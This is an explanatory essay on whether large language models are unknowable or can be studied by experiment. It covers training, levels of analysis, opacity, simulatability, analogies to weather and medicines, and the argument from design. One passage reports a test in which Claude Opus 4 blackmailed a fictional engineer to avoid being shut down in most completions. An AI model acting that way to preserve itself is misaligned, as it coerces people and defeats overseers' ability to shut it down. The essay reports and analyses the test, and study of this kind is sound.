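# Are large language models unknowable, or complicated systems that can be studied by experiment?

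## What is a language model, and why do people say nobody knows how it works?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The models are artificial neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic operations loosely based on the structure of the brain. Engineers write the arithmetic, and an automatic procedure called training then sets the billions of numbers that go into it. The companies that make these models often say they do not understand the result. The sentence "nobody understands how large language models work" appears in *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Some researchers think the sentence is true only for now, some think it will always be true of the most advanced systems, and others think it is false.

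### From text to prediction

Software first splits the text into tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. The model works on numbers, so it replaces each token with a long list of them and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list at each position in the text and adds the result back to that list.

Most layers have two parts. One, called attention, moves information between positions, and the other works on each position separately. velocityeleven's *Tracing Thought in Language Models* gives the example of a sentence with "Texas" in the fourth position, where attention can move information from that word to the word in the seventh. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a probability for every token it knows. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

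The part of a layer that handles each position separately consists largely of neurons, which are very small calculations. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a parameter (also called a weight), adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. Suppose a neuron has the parameters 0.5 and 3, and a function that replaces any negative sum with zero. Inputs of 2 and 1 give 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 4. Inputs of 2 and −1 give 1 − 3 = −2, which becomes 0. The 4 and the 0 are activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular text. The parameters stayed the same for both sets of inputs. Large models have billions or even trillions of parameters, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*.

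### Training

Researchers can't choose good parameter values in advance, so they start with random ones, feed the model a very large amount of text and have it predict each next token. The loss measures how badly it does. For one token, it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, while a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1. The model's loss on a text is the average over its tokens.

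A procedure called gradient descent then lowers this number. For each parameter *w*, calculus gives the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if *w* increased slightly. The procedure replaces *w* with *w* − *η* × slope, where *η* is a small step size, and updates all the parameters together. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott compares the parameters to knobs, like the one that sets the temperature of a shower, and training to turning each knob a little according to the error. The model makes trillions of predictions in this way. Developers usually then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's feedback, so that it follows instructions and answers questions instead of just continuing whatever text it is given.

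Nobody writes down a rule about France, grammar or arithmetic. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges uses addition as an example. The training text contains strings such as "73+37=110". A model cannot memorise every possible sum, so to predict such strings well it has to end up with some way of adding. The developers wrote the code for the network, the training procedure and the objective, but gradient descent produced the way of adding. The developers did not choose it and cannot find it by reading their code. Trott makes the same point about subtler abilities. Models' predictions are sensitive to whether a sentence is grammatical, and even to what a character in a story knows, although nobody trained them explicitly for either.

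### "Grown, not built"

Developers of language models often say that they do not understand how the models work. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote, "We do not understand how our own AI creations work", and called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He contrasted the models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say at a precise level why it chose one word over another. Amodei credited his co-founder Chris Olah with the remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compared training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. The grower chooses the water, the light and the trellis, but the exact shape develops during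 growth.

Trott has mixed feelings about the metaphor. It quickly shows how people can create a thing without fully understanding it, which is hard to get across to anyone who assumes that someone must understand how any man-made device, such as a toaster, works. But it does not explain exactly what the developers don't know. In Trott's plainer version, engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but often do not know why it ends up doing other things as well, or how it does them.

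Developers can observe more of a model than the comparison with a plant suggests. A gardener cannot read the state of every cell in a tomato plant, but a developer can read every parameter of a model and record every activation, which Quanta Magazine likens to having a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on each neuron. Developers can also change any of these numbers and see how the output changes. But reading the numbers does not by itself explain how the model works, and is of little help in predicting how it will respond to a new prompt.

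### Why a model is not like a database

Many people picture a chatbot as something much easier to inspect than a language model. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses a survey in which 45% of respondents thought that an AI tool looks up the exact answer to a question in a database. A language model has no such store of answers. Some chatbots do search the web or a company's files, but a separate program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input as text.

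A real database might have a table of countries, with one column for each country's name and another for its capital. An engineer can find where the database holds the capital of France by reading the schema, the written plan of its tables and columns, and then finding the row for France. The engineer can also follow a query, because the software can list its operations: open this table, find this row, return this column. Deleting the row for France removes the answer and leaves the row for Germany unchanged.

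A model that answers "Paris" has no obvious counterpart to the schema or to the row for France. Its developers know which layer each parameter is in and which numbers it multiplies, but they have no document listing the subject each parameter relates to. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes factual knowledge as "distributed across billions of opaque parameters". Deleting a fact is difficult for the same reason. An engineer can set any parameter to zero, but nothing marks the ones that matter for the capital of France, and those may matter for many other answers too. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) rates correcting or deleting a fact as easy in a knowledge base and difficult in a language model. Researchers have since used experiments to try to find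 and edit single facts inside models.

Following a database query is the only step that has a near counterpart in a language model. Anyone who has the parameters and enough computing power can repeat the whole calculation, multiplication by multiplication, and can reproduce the answer if the random choices are fixed. Some models' parameters are public, but only OpenAI's staff can do this for ChatGPT. No step in the resulting record is labelled "find France", however. The blogger kripken (2026) adds that people designed the database query language SQL and know it well, whereas whatever method a network uses to get from a question to an answer came out of training, and nobody defined it.

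Some engineers have responded by giving the model a database. Zhao and colleagues trained models to look up facts in an external store that people can edit and check, so that the models rely less on memorising them. *KARLA* (2026) describes a similar design and argues that facts held in parameters are difficult to inspect, correct or selectively update. Neither design would make much sense if people could read a model's parameters as easily as a table.

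### Three positions

People who agree on everything so far still disagree about what it means for understanding these systems. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds that some AI systems cannot be understood. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defines this as the claim that for certain decisions, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. His example is a network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred facts and all the network's weights is of little use to anybody. An explanation that names only the two most important facts is readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and could have changed the outcome. With billions of factors, the trade-off gets worse, and a completely accurate explanation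 is just a copy of the model. Yampolskiy's main case is a future superintelligent system, and he accepts that people can understand simple systems, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe. How far his claim applies to today's language models therefore needs a separate argument.

Amodei thinks models are not yet understood but can be studied. He hopes that interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its parameters and activations, will produce something like an MRI scan for AI, which would reliably find a model's flaws. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on this happening within five to ten years. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the field, which Amodei acknowledged when he wrote that the company would try to gain an advantage from it. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, is also optimistic, and told Quanta Magazine that researchers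 were "well ahead of where we were five years ago".

*Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) argues that people already understand neural networks because people designed and built them. Experts know a network's structure, its purpose and the mathematical task they set it, which is to map inputs to target outputs. Nobody can predict everything a network will do, but the same is true of pendulums and databases, which experts understand. On this view, talk of black boxes is mystification that helps to sell AI. Cybernetic Forests' *The Black Box Myth* makes the milder argument that the training data explain why models write the text they do, and only the precise mechanism is unknown. It treats that mechanism as a real research question, but argues that the industry has turned the question into a myth about itself.

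Amodei and Guest disagree less than their language suggests. Both accept that people know the training objective and the arithmetic. In a reply to Guest and colleagues, kripken says the dispute is about what lies between the two, namely the methods a trained network uses to get from input to output, and about whether someone who doesn't know those methods can be said to understand the system. Cognitive scientists have terms for these levels of analysis.

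### What "nobody knows" can mean

Apart from these disagreements, the sentence "nobody knows how it works" runs together four claims that call for different evidence.

The claim can mean that the public does not know, which is largely true. In the survey that Mishra discussed, only 28% of respondents chose the answer that a chatbot guesses which words should come next, and 21% believed it follows a script. But anyone can look this information up, so the responses don't show what specialists know.

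"Nobody knows how it works" can mean that experts do not know today. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that developers do not understand how models do most of the things they do. The word "most" matters, because even Gyges, who stresses how little anyone understands, counts a very small number of things that researchers can explain about as precisely as they could explain a mousetrap. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes interpreting networks with billions of parameters as an unsolved problem. Anthropic also told prospective investors in 2026 that it may not fully understand how its own models work, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. Such filings list almost every conceivable risk, so the admission is weak evidence of how much is not understood, but it gives some reason to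 doubt that companies profess ignorance only to make their products sound impressive.

A different claim is that finding out how a model works takes too much work. A person reading one parameter per second would need more than 3,000 years to read 100 billion. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, cite a study in which Google DeepMind researchers spent months on how one 70-billion-parameter model did a specific task and could explain it only partially. They also doubt that anyone could shrink a file of several terabytes roughly a billionfold, to a paragraph that a person can understand. Such a summary would probably leave out the rare cases that matter most for safety. They advise studying models at a coarser scale, as meteorologists study weather without tracking molecules. Better tools can also reduce the work, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic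 was working on automating the slowest parts of the search.

The strongest claim is that finding out how a model works is impossible, regardless of resources. Yampolskiy argues this for superintelligent systems, and Gyges predicts something close to it for some future systems. Gyges reasons that if training leaves nothing wasted in a network, no description shorter than the network itself can be correct, and the network is too large for anyone to hold in mind. Both arguments depend on demanding standards, since Yampolskiy asks for an explanation that is completely accurate and Gyges for one that includes everything the network uses. A doctor's explanation of a fever can be useful without meeting either standard. Experts' present ignorance doesn't show whether the problem is impossible or merely unfinished, because we would expect it in either case.

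## What would count as understanding such a system?

Yampolskiy asks for an explanation that is both complete and readable, which nobody has for a large model. Guest and colleagues count knowledge of the design as understanding, so in their sense people understood these models before running them. No experiment can settle the dispute while the two sides mean different things by "understanding." Philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed more exact standards, many originally for brains and computer simulations.

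### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what a correct solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents information and what steps it takes. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

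One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level it performs addition, which explains why the order of the items doesn't affect the total. At the algorithmic level it might add digits from right to left and carry, or convert everything to binary first. At the implementation level it might contain gears or transistors. Someone who knows only that the register adds can predict every total, but couldn't repair it if the carrying mechanism stuck.

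*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. Developers know the computational level best because they chose the training objective, and knowing the objective helps predict some of a model's behavior. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that should not matter. The paper describes a test of this idea on GPT-4, a model from 2023. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. Newer models may count better. The training objective alone was enough to predict this weakness, but the test did not show how GPT-4 counted.

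Authors who use Marr's scheme disagree about which facts belong at which level. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that computer hardware follows simple rules, that the software defines the calculation as a series of matrix multiplications, and that developers specify the objective. On that reading, people know all three levels but still cannot predict a model's abilities from its objective, training data and architecture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place the matrix multiplications at the implementation level, where they think people know essentially everything. They reserve the algorithmic level for whatever method the model acquired in training. Their division is more useful here because a model that adds by carrying and one that adds in some other way both multiply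 matrices, so knowing that a model multiplies matrices is not enough to identify its method.

### Opaque to whom?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity relative to the person trying to understand a process. He was writing about computer simulations, which perform far more calculations than anyone could check. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) quotes his 2009 definition, under which a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a given moment if X does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) Humphreys also called a process essentially opaque to X if X's own nature makes it impossible for X to know all those elements, which is a stronger condition.

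Ordinary opacity can end when the person studying a system learns more about it. Essential opacity is permanent for a given knower, but the same system might not be opaque to a different one. For example, a being with a better memory and more time might be able to follow a calculation that no human could survey in a lifetime. Calling a system "essentially opaque to humans" is therefore a weaker claim than calling it "unknowable".

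*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that restrictions on access, as well as complexity, can make a model opaque. If OpenAI published ChatGPT's parameters, it would remove one such restriction, but the model would be just as complex.

Beisbart objects that Humphreys never made clear which elements are "epistemically relevant". If the elements are large, such as the state of the simulated atmosphere at noon each day, they plainly matter, but they are few enough for a scientist to know, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, nobody could know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition matters.

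The same dilemma applies to language models. If every multiplication is a relevant element, then any large model is essentially opaque to people, but so is much ordinary software that nobody calls mysterious. If the relevant elements are steps such as "identify the country" and "recall its capital", whether people can know them is a matter for experiment. Beisbart prefers to call a method opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. This definition is less precise than Humphreys's, but it allows for progress in understanding.

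Humphreys later extended the worry to neural networks because the computer, not a person, constructs their internal representations. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) thinks this is too pessimistic, because scientists who use such networks keep control of other important components of the system.

### Working through the calculation

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton considers a more concrete test, called simulatability. A model passes if a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A single neuron with two inputs passes, but a model with 100 billion parameters fails, because nobody could even read through them all in a lifetime. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human abilities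 are limited enough that a model of that size would fail under any sensible time limit.

Simulatability depends on a model's size, not its kind. A small neural network may pass the test, while a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions) fails if it has enough branches, even though people often cite decision trees as a transparent method. Passing is also not sufficient for understanding. A clerk could do every multiplication in a small network correctly and get the right output without being able to say what the intermediate numbers meant.

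Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A third property, algorithmic transparency, applies to the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution for some simple models, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Lipton adds that humans have none of these forms of transparency. The explanations people give each other for their decisions are still often useful, so a standard that rules out all understanding of other people is probably too strict for models as well.

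### Understanding the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, begin by noting that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but the trained network has millions of parameters. Students learn to understand the code in an ordinary university course, yet the researchers say nobody feels that they grasp how the trained network works.

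Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difference to compactness, which they regard as necessary for any meaningful understanding, at least so far. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have long tried to reduce Go to instruction books, with limited success, because after any short list of rules, the remaining ones still carry a lot of information about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that most of what people know about the world is like Go. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. No short principle yields these facts, so a system that has learned them must store them. The best compressed versions of image-recognition networks they knew of still had about 100,000 free parameters and were no easier for a person to read.

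Lillicrap and Kording recommend understanding a network through its architecture (how its parts connect), its objective (what the loss measures) and its learning rule (how training changes the parameters). Descriptions of these fit on a few pages, even if no compact account of the trained parameters exists. They are useful because engineers can use them to build a new network for a new task, while someone with only the finished parameters could do little except run them on the original task. Lillicrap and Kording add that people may one day find a compact account of a trained network, or a proof that there is none.

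Their account leaves several questions open, and the first concerns the training data. If a company trains two models with the same architecture, objective and learning rule, one on English text and the other on Swahili, only the second can write Swahili. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of networks that process images, similarly calls the dataset an undeniably non-compact part of such a description. The architecture, objective and learning rule explain a model's abilities only together with its training text, which is far too long for anyone to read.

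How well people understand learning is also in doubt. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) finds nothing mysterious in how people train networks, which is true of the procedure, since students program it for themselves. But Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that knowing the procedure is not the same as understanding what happens when it runs. The update to each parameter depends on the current values of all the others, and changes the conditions for the next update. Small choices can have large effects. In one experiment they cite, training succeeded when researchers drew a network's initial parameters from one bell curve, but never settled on a solution when they used another that differed in a single setting. Engineers have few principles for predicting such outcomes and often choose the starting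 values by trial and error. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be impossible to remove. Their argument is conceptual, not a proof, and it concerns how training unfolds, which researchers might not understand even if they fully understood the finished model.

Someone who knows the architecture, the objective and the learning rule still cannot explain why a model gave the wrong capital for Australia, or predict whether it will give the right one when the question is in rhyme. A sound procedure is also not evidence that a particular product of it is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) reports a similar argument about simulations: nobody trusts a person's arithmetic merely because the rules of arithmetic are sound, and the person also needs a record of getting sums right.

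The neuroscientist Jessica Thompson questions the demand for compactness. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), she points out that what scientists find intelligible depends on their training and tools and changes over time, whereas the truth of an explanation does not. If the true explanation of some behaviour is long, a preference for short ones will lead researchers away from it. Thompson's point is fair, but researchers still need explanations short enough to use.

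### Five achievements

Most of these disagreements become easier to handle if "understanding" is divided into separate achievements. For a language model there are at least five:

- describing the mechanism, which means saying what parts and steps turn the input into the output;
- predicting new behaviour, such as the response to a kind of question that nobody has tried;
- changing behaviour on purpose, for example correcting one false belief without disturbing anything else;
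- explaining why the model gave this answer and not another, such as "Sydney" instead of "Canberra";
- bounding the behaviour, which means showing that the model will never do a certain thing, whatever the input.

Anyone who has a model's parameters can run it and read the result, so prediction has to mean something else here. Stein and Raidl use a suitable standard from the philosophy of science, by which a scientist has pragmatic understanding of a system if they can tell in general terms what it will do without calculating it exactly, and can intervene in it successfully.

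Aspirin shows that it is possible to have some of the five without the others. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and for seven decades doctors could predict that it would bring down a fever, and could adjust the effect by changing the dose, without knowing the mechanism. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. Prostaglandins also protect the lining of the stomach, so the discovery explained why aspirin can cause bleeding there. Doctors still could not explain why one patient bled and another on the same dose did not, or set a limit to what else the drug might do. Nobody had deduced from the mechanism that aspirin was linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness, in children who took it for flu or chickenpox. Studies found that link in the early 1980s.

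A simple equation shows the opposite pattern. Biologists use the logistic map to model a population from one generation to the next, and Stein and Raidl use it to illustrate sensitivity to starting conditions:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *r* *x*ₙ (1 − *x*ₙ)

Here *x*ₙ is the size of the population in generation *n*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *r* is its growth rate. The equation describes the mechanism completely. If *r* = 4 and *x* starts at 0.51, the next value is 4 × 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.9996, and the value after ten steps is about 0.530. If *x* starts at 0.52, the value after ten steps is about 0.996. Predicting the population ten generations ahead therefore requires measuring it almost exactly at the start. But it is easy to prove that the population never exceeds 1 when *r* = 4, because *x*(1 − *x*) is largest at *x* = ½, where it equals ¼.

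People could predict and control aspirin's effects before they knew its mechanism. With the logistic map, we know the mechanism and a firm bound on its behavior but can predict little of what it will do. So evidence that we can do one of these things is not automatically evidence that we can do the others. If a company can reliably make its model more polite, that does not show that it knows how the model works, and tracing the steps behind one answer does not show that the model is safe.

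### What makes an explanation a good one

Thompson notes that explanations answer questions about particular phenomena, not about whole objects. "Explain the brain" and "explain ChatGPT" are each shorthand for a very long list of questions. Thompson also warns against relying on the feeling of having understood, and quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's remark that the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding.

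Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a stricter criterion for explanations of neural networks. They call interpretability a "strange science" because its objects are artificial and mathematical, and researchers can observe them with perfect precision but must still study them by experiment, as naturalists study animals. In their view, a good explanation compresses, using regularities to account for many observations in a short statement. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but doesn't help anyone understand it. The explanation must also be faithful to the model, and they distinguish two kinds of faithfulness.

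An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. For example, a network that receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and returns *a*² − *b*² might square both numbers and subtract, or it might multiply *a* − *b* by *a* + *b*. For the inputs 5 and 3, the first method gives 25 − 9 = 16 and the second gives 2 × 8 = 16. The two methods give the same output for every possible input, so testing the network's behaviour could not show which one it uses. A researcher would have to look inside the network for activations that correspond to 25 and 9, or to 2 and 8.

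People may not be able to find such explanations in large models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field depends on the conjecture that humans can understand the methods that networks learn, insofar as those methods work on new cases. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that if it is false, this kind of research cannot succeed. Stating this assumption openly lets researchers look for evidence for or against it in experiments on real models.

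They also argue that a model has one ideal explanation, which researchers try to approximate. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea of a single correct way to divide a network into parts. A biologist may study an ecosystem, an animal, an organ or a cell, and none of these is the one true level. They suggest that the best division of a network likewise depends on whether the researcher wants to control its outputs, detect deception or predict how it will handle new cases. They seem right about the choice of level, but researchers can still test the claims they make at the level they choose. A claim that a certain part of a network represents Paris can be useful for one purpose and irrelevant for another, and in either case researchers can test it by changing that part and watching the output.

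Williams and colleagues also think that interpretability researchers underrate the study of behaviour. To philosophers, a mechanistic explanation is an account of how organised parts and their activities produce a phenomenon, so researchers must first establish what the phenomenon is. Careful tests of where a model fails can also rule out some proposed mechanisms before anyone examines its internals.

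### Weather, medicines, plants, brains and steam engines

People often argue about language models by comparing them with other things that nobody fully understands. A discussion on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, contains most of the usual comparisons. The post that began it, *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, argues that the public wrongly imagines a programmer behind everything ChatGPT can do. Its author concedes that researchers understand the architecture and know a good deal about training and a few things about the insides of models, but says they don't know the specific algorithms that a trained model runs.

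One commenter distinguished artefacts whose behaviour engineers can usually explain, such as bridges, planes and the Linux operating system, from those whose behaviour they usually cannot, such as cultivated plants, most medicines and trained models. The commenter added that it would still be misleading to say "we have no idea" how medicines work. Another commenter said the same of weather, rocket exhaust and other people's brains, and argued that people can control a process without being able to intervene at every point in it. For example, engineers cannot redirect exhaust once it has ignited, but they can redesign the rocket. Similarly, developers can choose a model's training data, and the commenter predicted that any model good at chess would prove to have been trained on plenty of chess text.

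The post's author replied that people feel comfortable with AI largely because they think it is ordinary software, and that hearing it resembles the weather would not reassure them. That may be true of public opinion, but "no idea" is wrong as a description of what researchers know, as the author's own concessions show. Of the five achievements, the phrase is closest to accurate for explaining why a model gave one answer and not another.

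Weather shows that people can understand a system and still fail to predict it, but not that they understand language models. Meteorologists know the physical laws and have useful concepts at an intermediate scale, such as fronts and areas of low pressure. Their forecasts fail mainly because they cannot measure the atmosphere exactly and small errors grow. Researchers who have a model's parameters face no measurement error and can rerun the same input as often as they like, but they lack a full set of intermediate concepts equivalent to fronts.

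Medicines are a better match, since regulators approve them based on trials, whether or not anyone knows the mechanism. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) describes a similar view of computers, held by some philosophers, that people may believe a system's output if tests, past performance and expert knowledge show that the system is reliable. But it is hard to know how far the reliability extends. In one of the paper's examples, a neural network that replaced part of a climate model was highly accurate in tests but failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 °C, which was beyond anything in its training data. Drug trials have the same problem, but people take medicines in known doses for known complaints, while chatbot users can type anything. A LessWrong commenter noted another difference, which is that a medicine endangers only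 the people who take it, while a very capable AI system might be harder to contain.

Plant breeding resembles training a language model in that the breeder selects for results without designing the biochemistry. Plant breeding's safety record rests on thousands of years of experience, although new varieties are occasionally toxic. No language model has a record of even ten years, and developers replace their models every few months.

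People can predict and explain a fair amount of what others do without knowing anything about the neurons involved. This works partly because people resemble one another. As one participant put it, human preferences are mostly "not too crazy", and human abilities are not superhuman. A model trained on human writing may imitate human habits, but GPT-4's letter-counting results show that it can be badly wrong to assume that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for the model. Researchers can partly compensate for this difference because they have full access to a model's internals.

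Optimists compare language models to steam engines. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam pump in 1712, and James Watt greatly improved on it later in the century, long before anyone had a correct theory of heat. Thermodynamics, which grew out of Sadi Carnot's 1824 study of engines, then provided a limit on every possible heat engine, which tinkering could not. No engine that takes in heat at temperature *T*ₕ and gives it off at *T*꜀ can turn more than 1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ of that heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Between boiling water (373 K) and a room at 20 °C (293 K), the limit is about 21%.

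A comparable theory of language models would be a major advance, and the scaling laws that relate a model's loss to its size may be a first step. But Lillicrap and Kording make an argument about brains that also applies to trained networks and gives reason for caution. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, but the parts of a trained network are not interchangeable, and its parameters carry the effects of everything it has been trained on.

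## Do we already understand language models because we built them?

Neural networks are entirely human-made, unlike the weather and the brain. Guest and colleagues argue in a May 2026 preprint that this makes it wrong to call them mysterious. The preprint's subtitle refers to "mysterianism", the philosophical idea that human beings cannot understand the mind. Guest and colleagues call applying that idea to engineered systems "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst".

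### The argument from design

Guest and colleagues start from the fact that designers know a network's structure, its purpose and the function they want it to approximate. The designers wrote all this down before they ran anything, while someone who dug up an unfamiliar machine would have to work it out.

An obvious objection is that a language model has billions of parts. Guest and colleagues respond by looking at one of them. A single unit does much the same thing as logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of an event from a measurement *x*:

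*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*x* − *μ*)/*s*))

Here exp(*z*) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power *z*. If *x* is the number of hours a student studied for an exam and *p* is the chance of passing, then *μ* is the number of hours that gives a 50% chance, and *s* sets how gradually the chance rises. If *μ* = 10 and *s* = 2, a student who studied for 14 hours has a chance of 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. A statistician finds *μ* and *s* by fitting the formula to past students' results.

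To see the resemblance to a neuron, write *w* for 1/*s* and *b* for −*μ*/*s*. In the example, *w* = 0.5 and *b* = −5. The formula then extends easily to several measurements:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)))

A neuron has the same form, a weighted sum put through a fixed function. Stein and Raidl call the constant *b* the bias. Most neurons in today's language models use a different fixed function, but that doesn't make them harder to understand. The last step of a language model, which produces the probabilities for the next token, is logistic regression extended to many outcomes.

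Guest and colleagues ask what changes when there are hundreds or thousands of units, if we already understand one. Statisticians have long made similar points. *Neural Networks and Statistical Models* describes the most commonly used networks of its day as "nothing more than nonlinear regression and discriminant models", which anyone could run with standard statistical software. Guest and colleagues accept that networks behave unpredictably, but note that a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) does too, and students of mechanics can write down its equations.

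They do admit that people don't understand one thing, the data that a network stores in compressed form. They compare the network to a library that someone has digitised and made searchable. The documents are the interesting thing to understand, they say, rather than the paper in the old library or the query language in the new one. On this view, networks and databases "exclusively house data", and neither embodies any understanding of the world.

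### Who benefits from talk of black boxes?

Guest and colleagues object that mystification helps to sell AI. They also criticise researchers who run studies on networks in place of human participants, calling this a dereliction of scientific duty. The complaint about mystification is older than ChatGPT. In a 2016 talk, *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, Tal Yarkoni found the "mysterian" view surprising because the people who expressed it often understood an enormous amount about the systems they studied.

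In *The Black Box Myth*, written for Tech Policy Press, Eryk Salvaggio is more concerned with accountability. Companies choose the training data, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, and the standards for assessing its answers. They could publish all of this without explaining how any neuron works, but talk of black boxes makes their choices look like mysteries. Salvaggio's example is a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The prompt included emails from an engineer who planned to shut the model down and who seemed to be having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail in 84% of the completions, and some press coverage focused on the idea that the model was a black box. Salvaggio points out that the prompt left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting shutdown, and argues that it simply continued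 the story it was given. This reasonably explains why blackmail was likely, but not why the other 16% of completions ended differently.

Companies can also profit from claiming that language models are understood. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. The firm used this claim to argue that openly published models were safe, and researchers at leading AI laboratories objected. The source is a campaign site, but the episode shows that both sides have commercial motives, so we can't use those motives to decide which side is right.

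### What one unit cannot do

The step from one unit to many is easiest to check on a very small problem. XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No single unit can compute it. Suppose a unit answers 1 whenever *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero, which is where the logistic formula gives more than 50%. To get XOR right, it would have to meet four conditions:

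- *b* ≤ 0, so that inputs of 0 and 0 give 0;
- *w*₁ + *b* > 0, so that 1 and 0 give 1;
- *w*₂ + *b* > 0, so that 0 and 1 give 1;
- *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0, so that 1 and 1 give 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Since *b* is zero or negative, subtracting *b* cannot make the left side smaller, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* must also be above zero, which contradicts the last condition.

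A second layer solves the problem. The first layer passes on *x*₁ and *x*₂ and also computes a number *h*, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The output unit then calculates *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*h* − ½ and outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the result is ½, so the output is 1. If both inputs are 1, the result is 1 + 1 − 2 − ½ = −½, and if both are 0, it is also −½, so the output is 0.

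So a group of units can do something that none of its members can. Knowing all the arithmetic in this network still doesn't settle which method it uses, though Guest and colleagues could fairly say that nothing about it is hidden. *Is Interpreting Neural Networks Mathematically Well Defined* (2025) describes two students who analyse an XOR network of this kind. One concludes that the output unit is an AND gate, which checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. The other concludes that it is an OR gate, which checks whether the first input is on without the second, or the second without the first. Both readings fit the same sum, because (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *h*) + (1 − *h*) and (*x*₁ − *h*) + (*x*₂ − *h*) differ only by a constant, which the bias absorbs. This is also awkward for Guest's critics, who tend to speak of *the* algorithm inside a network as though there must be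 exactly one.

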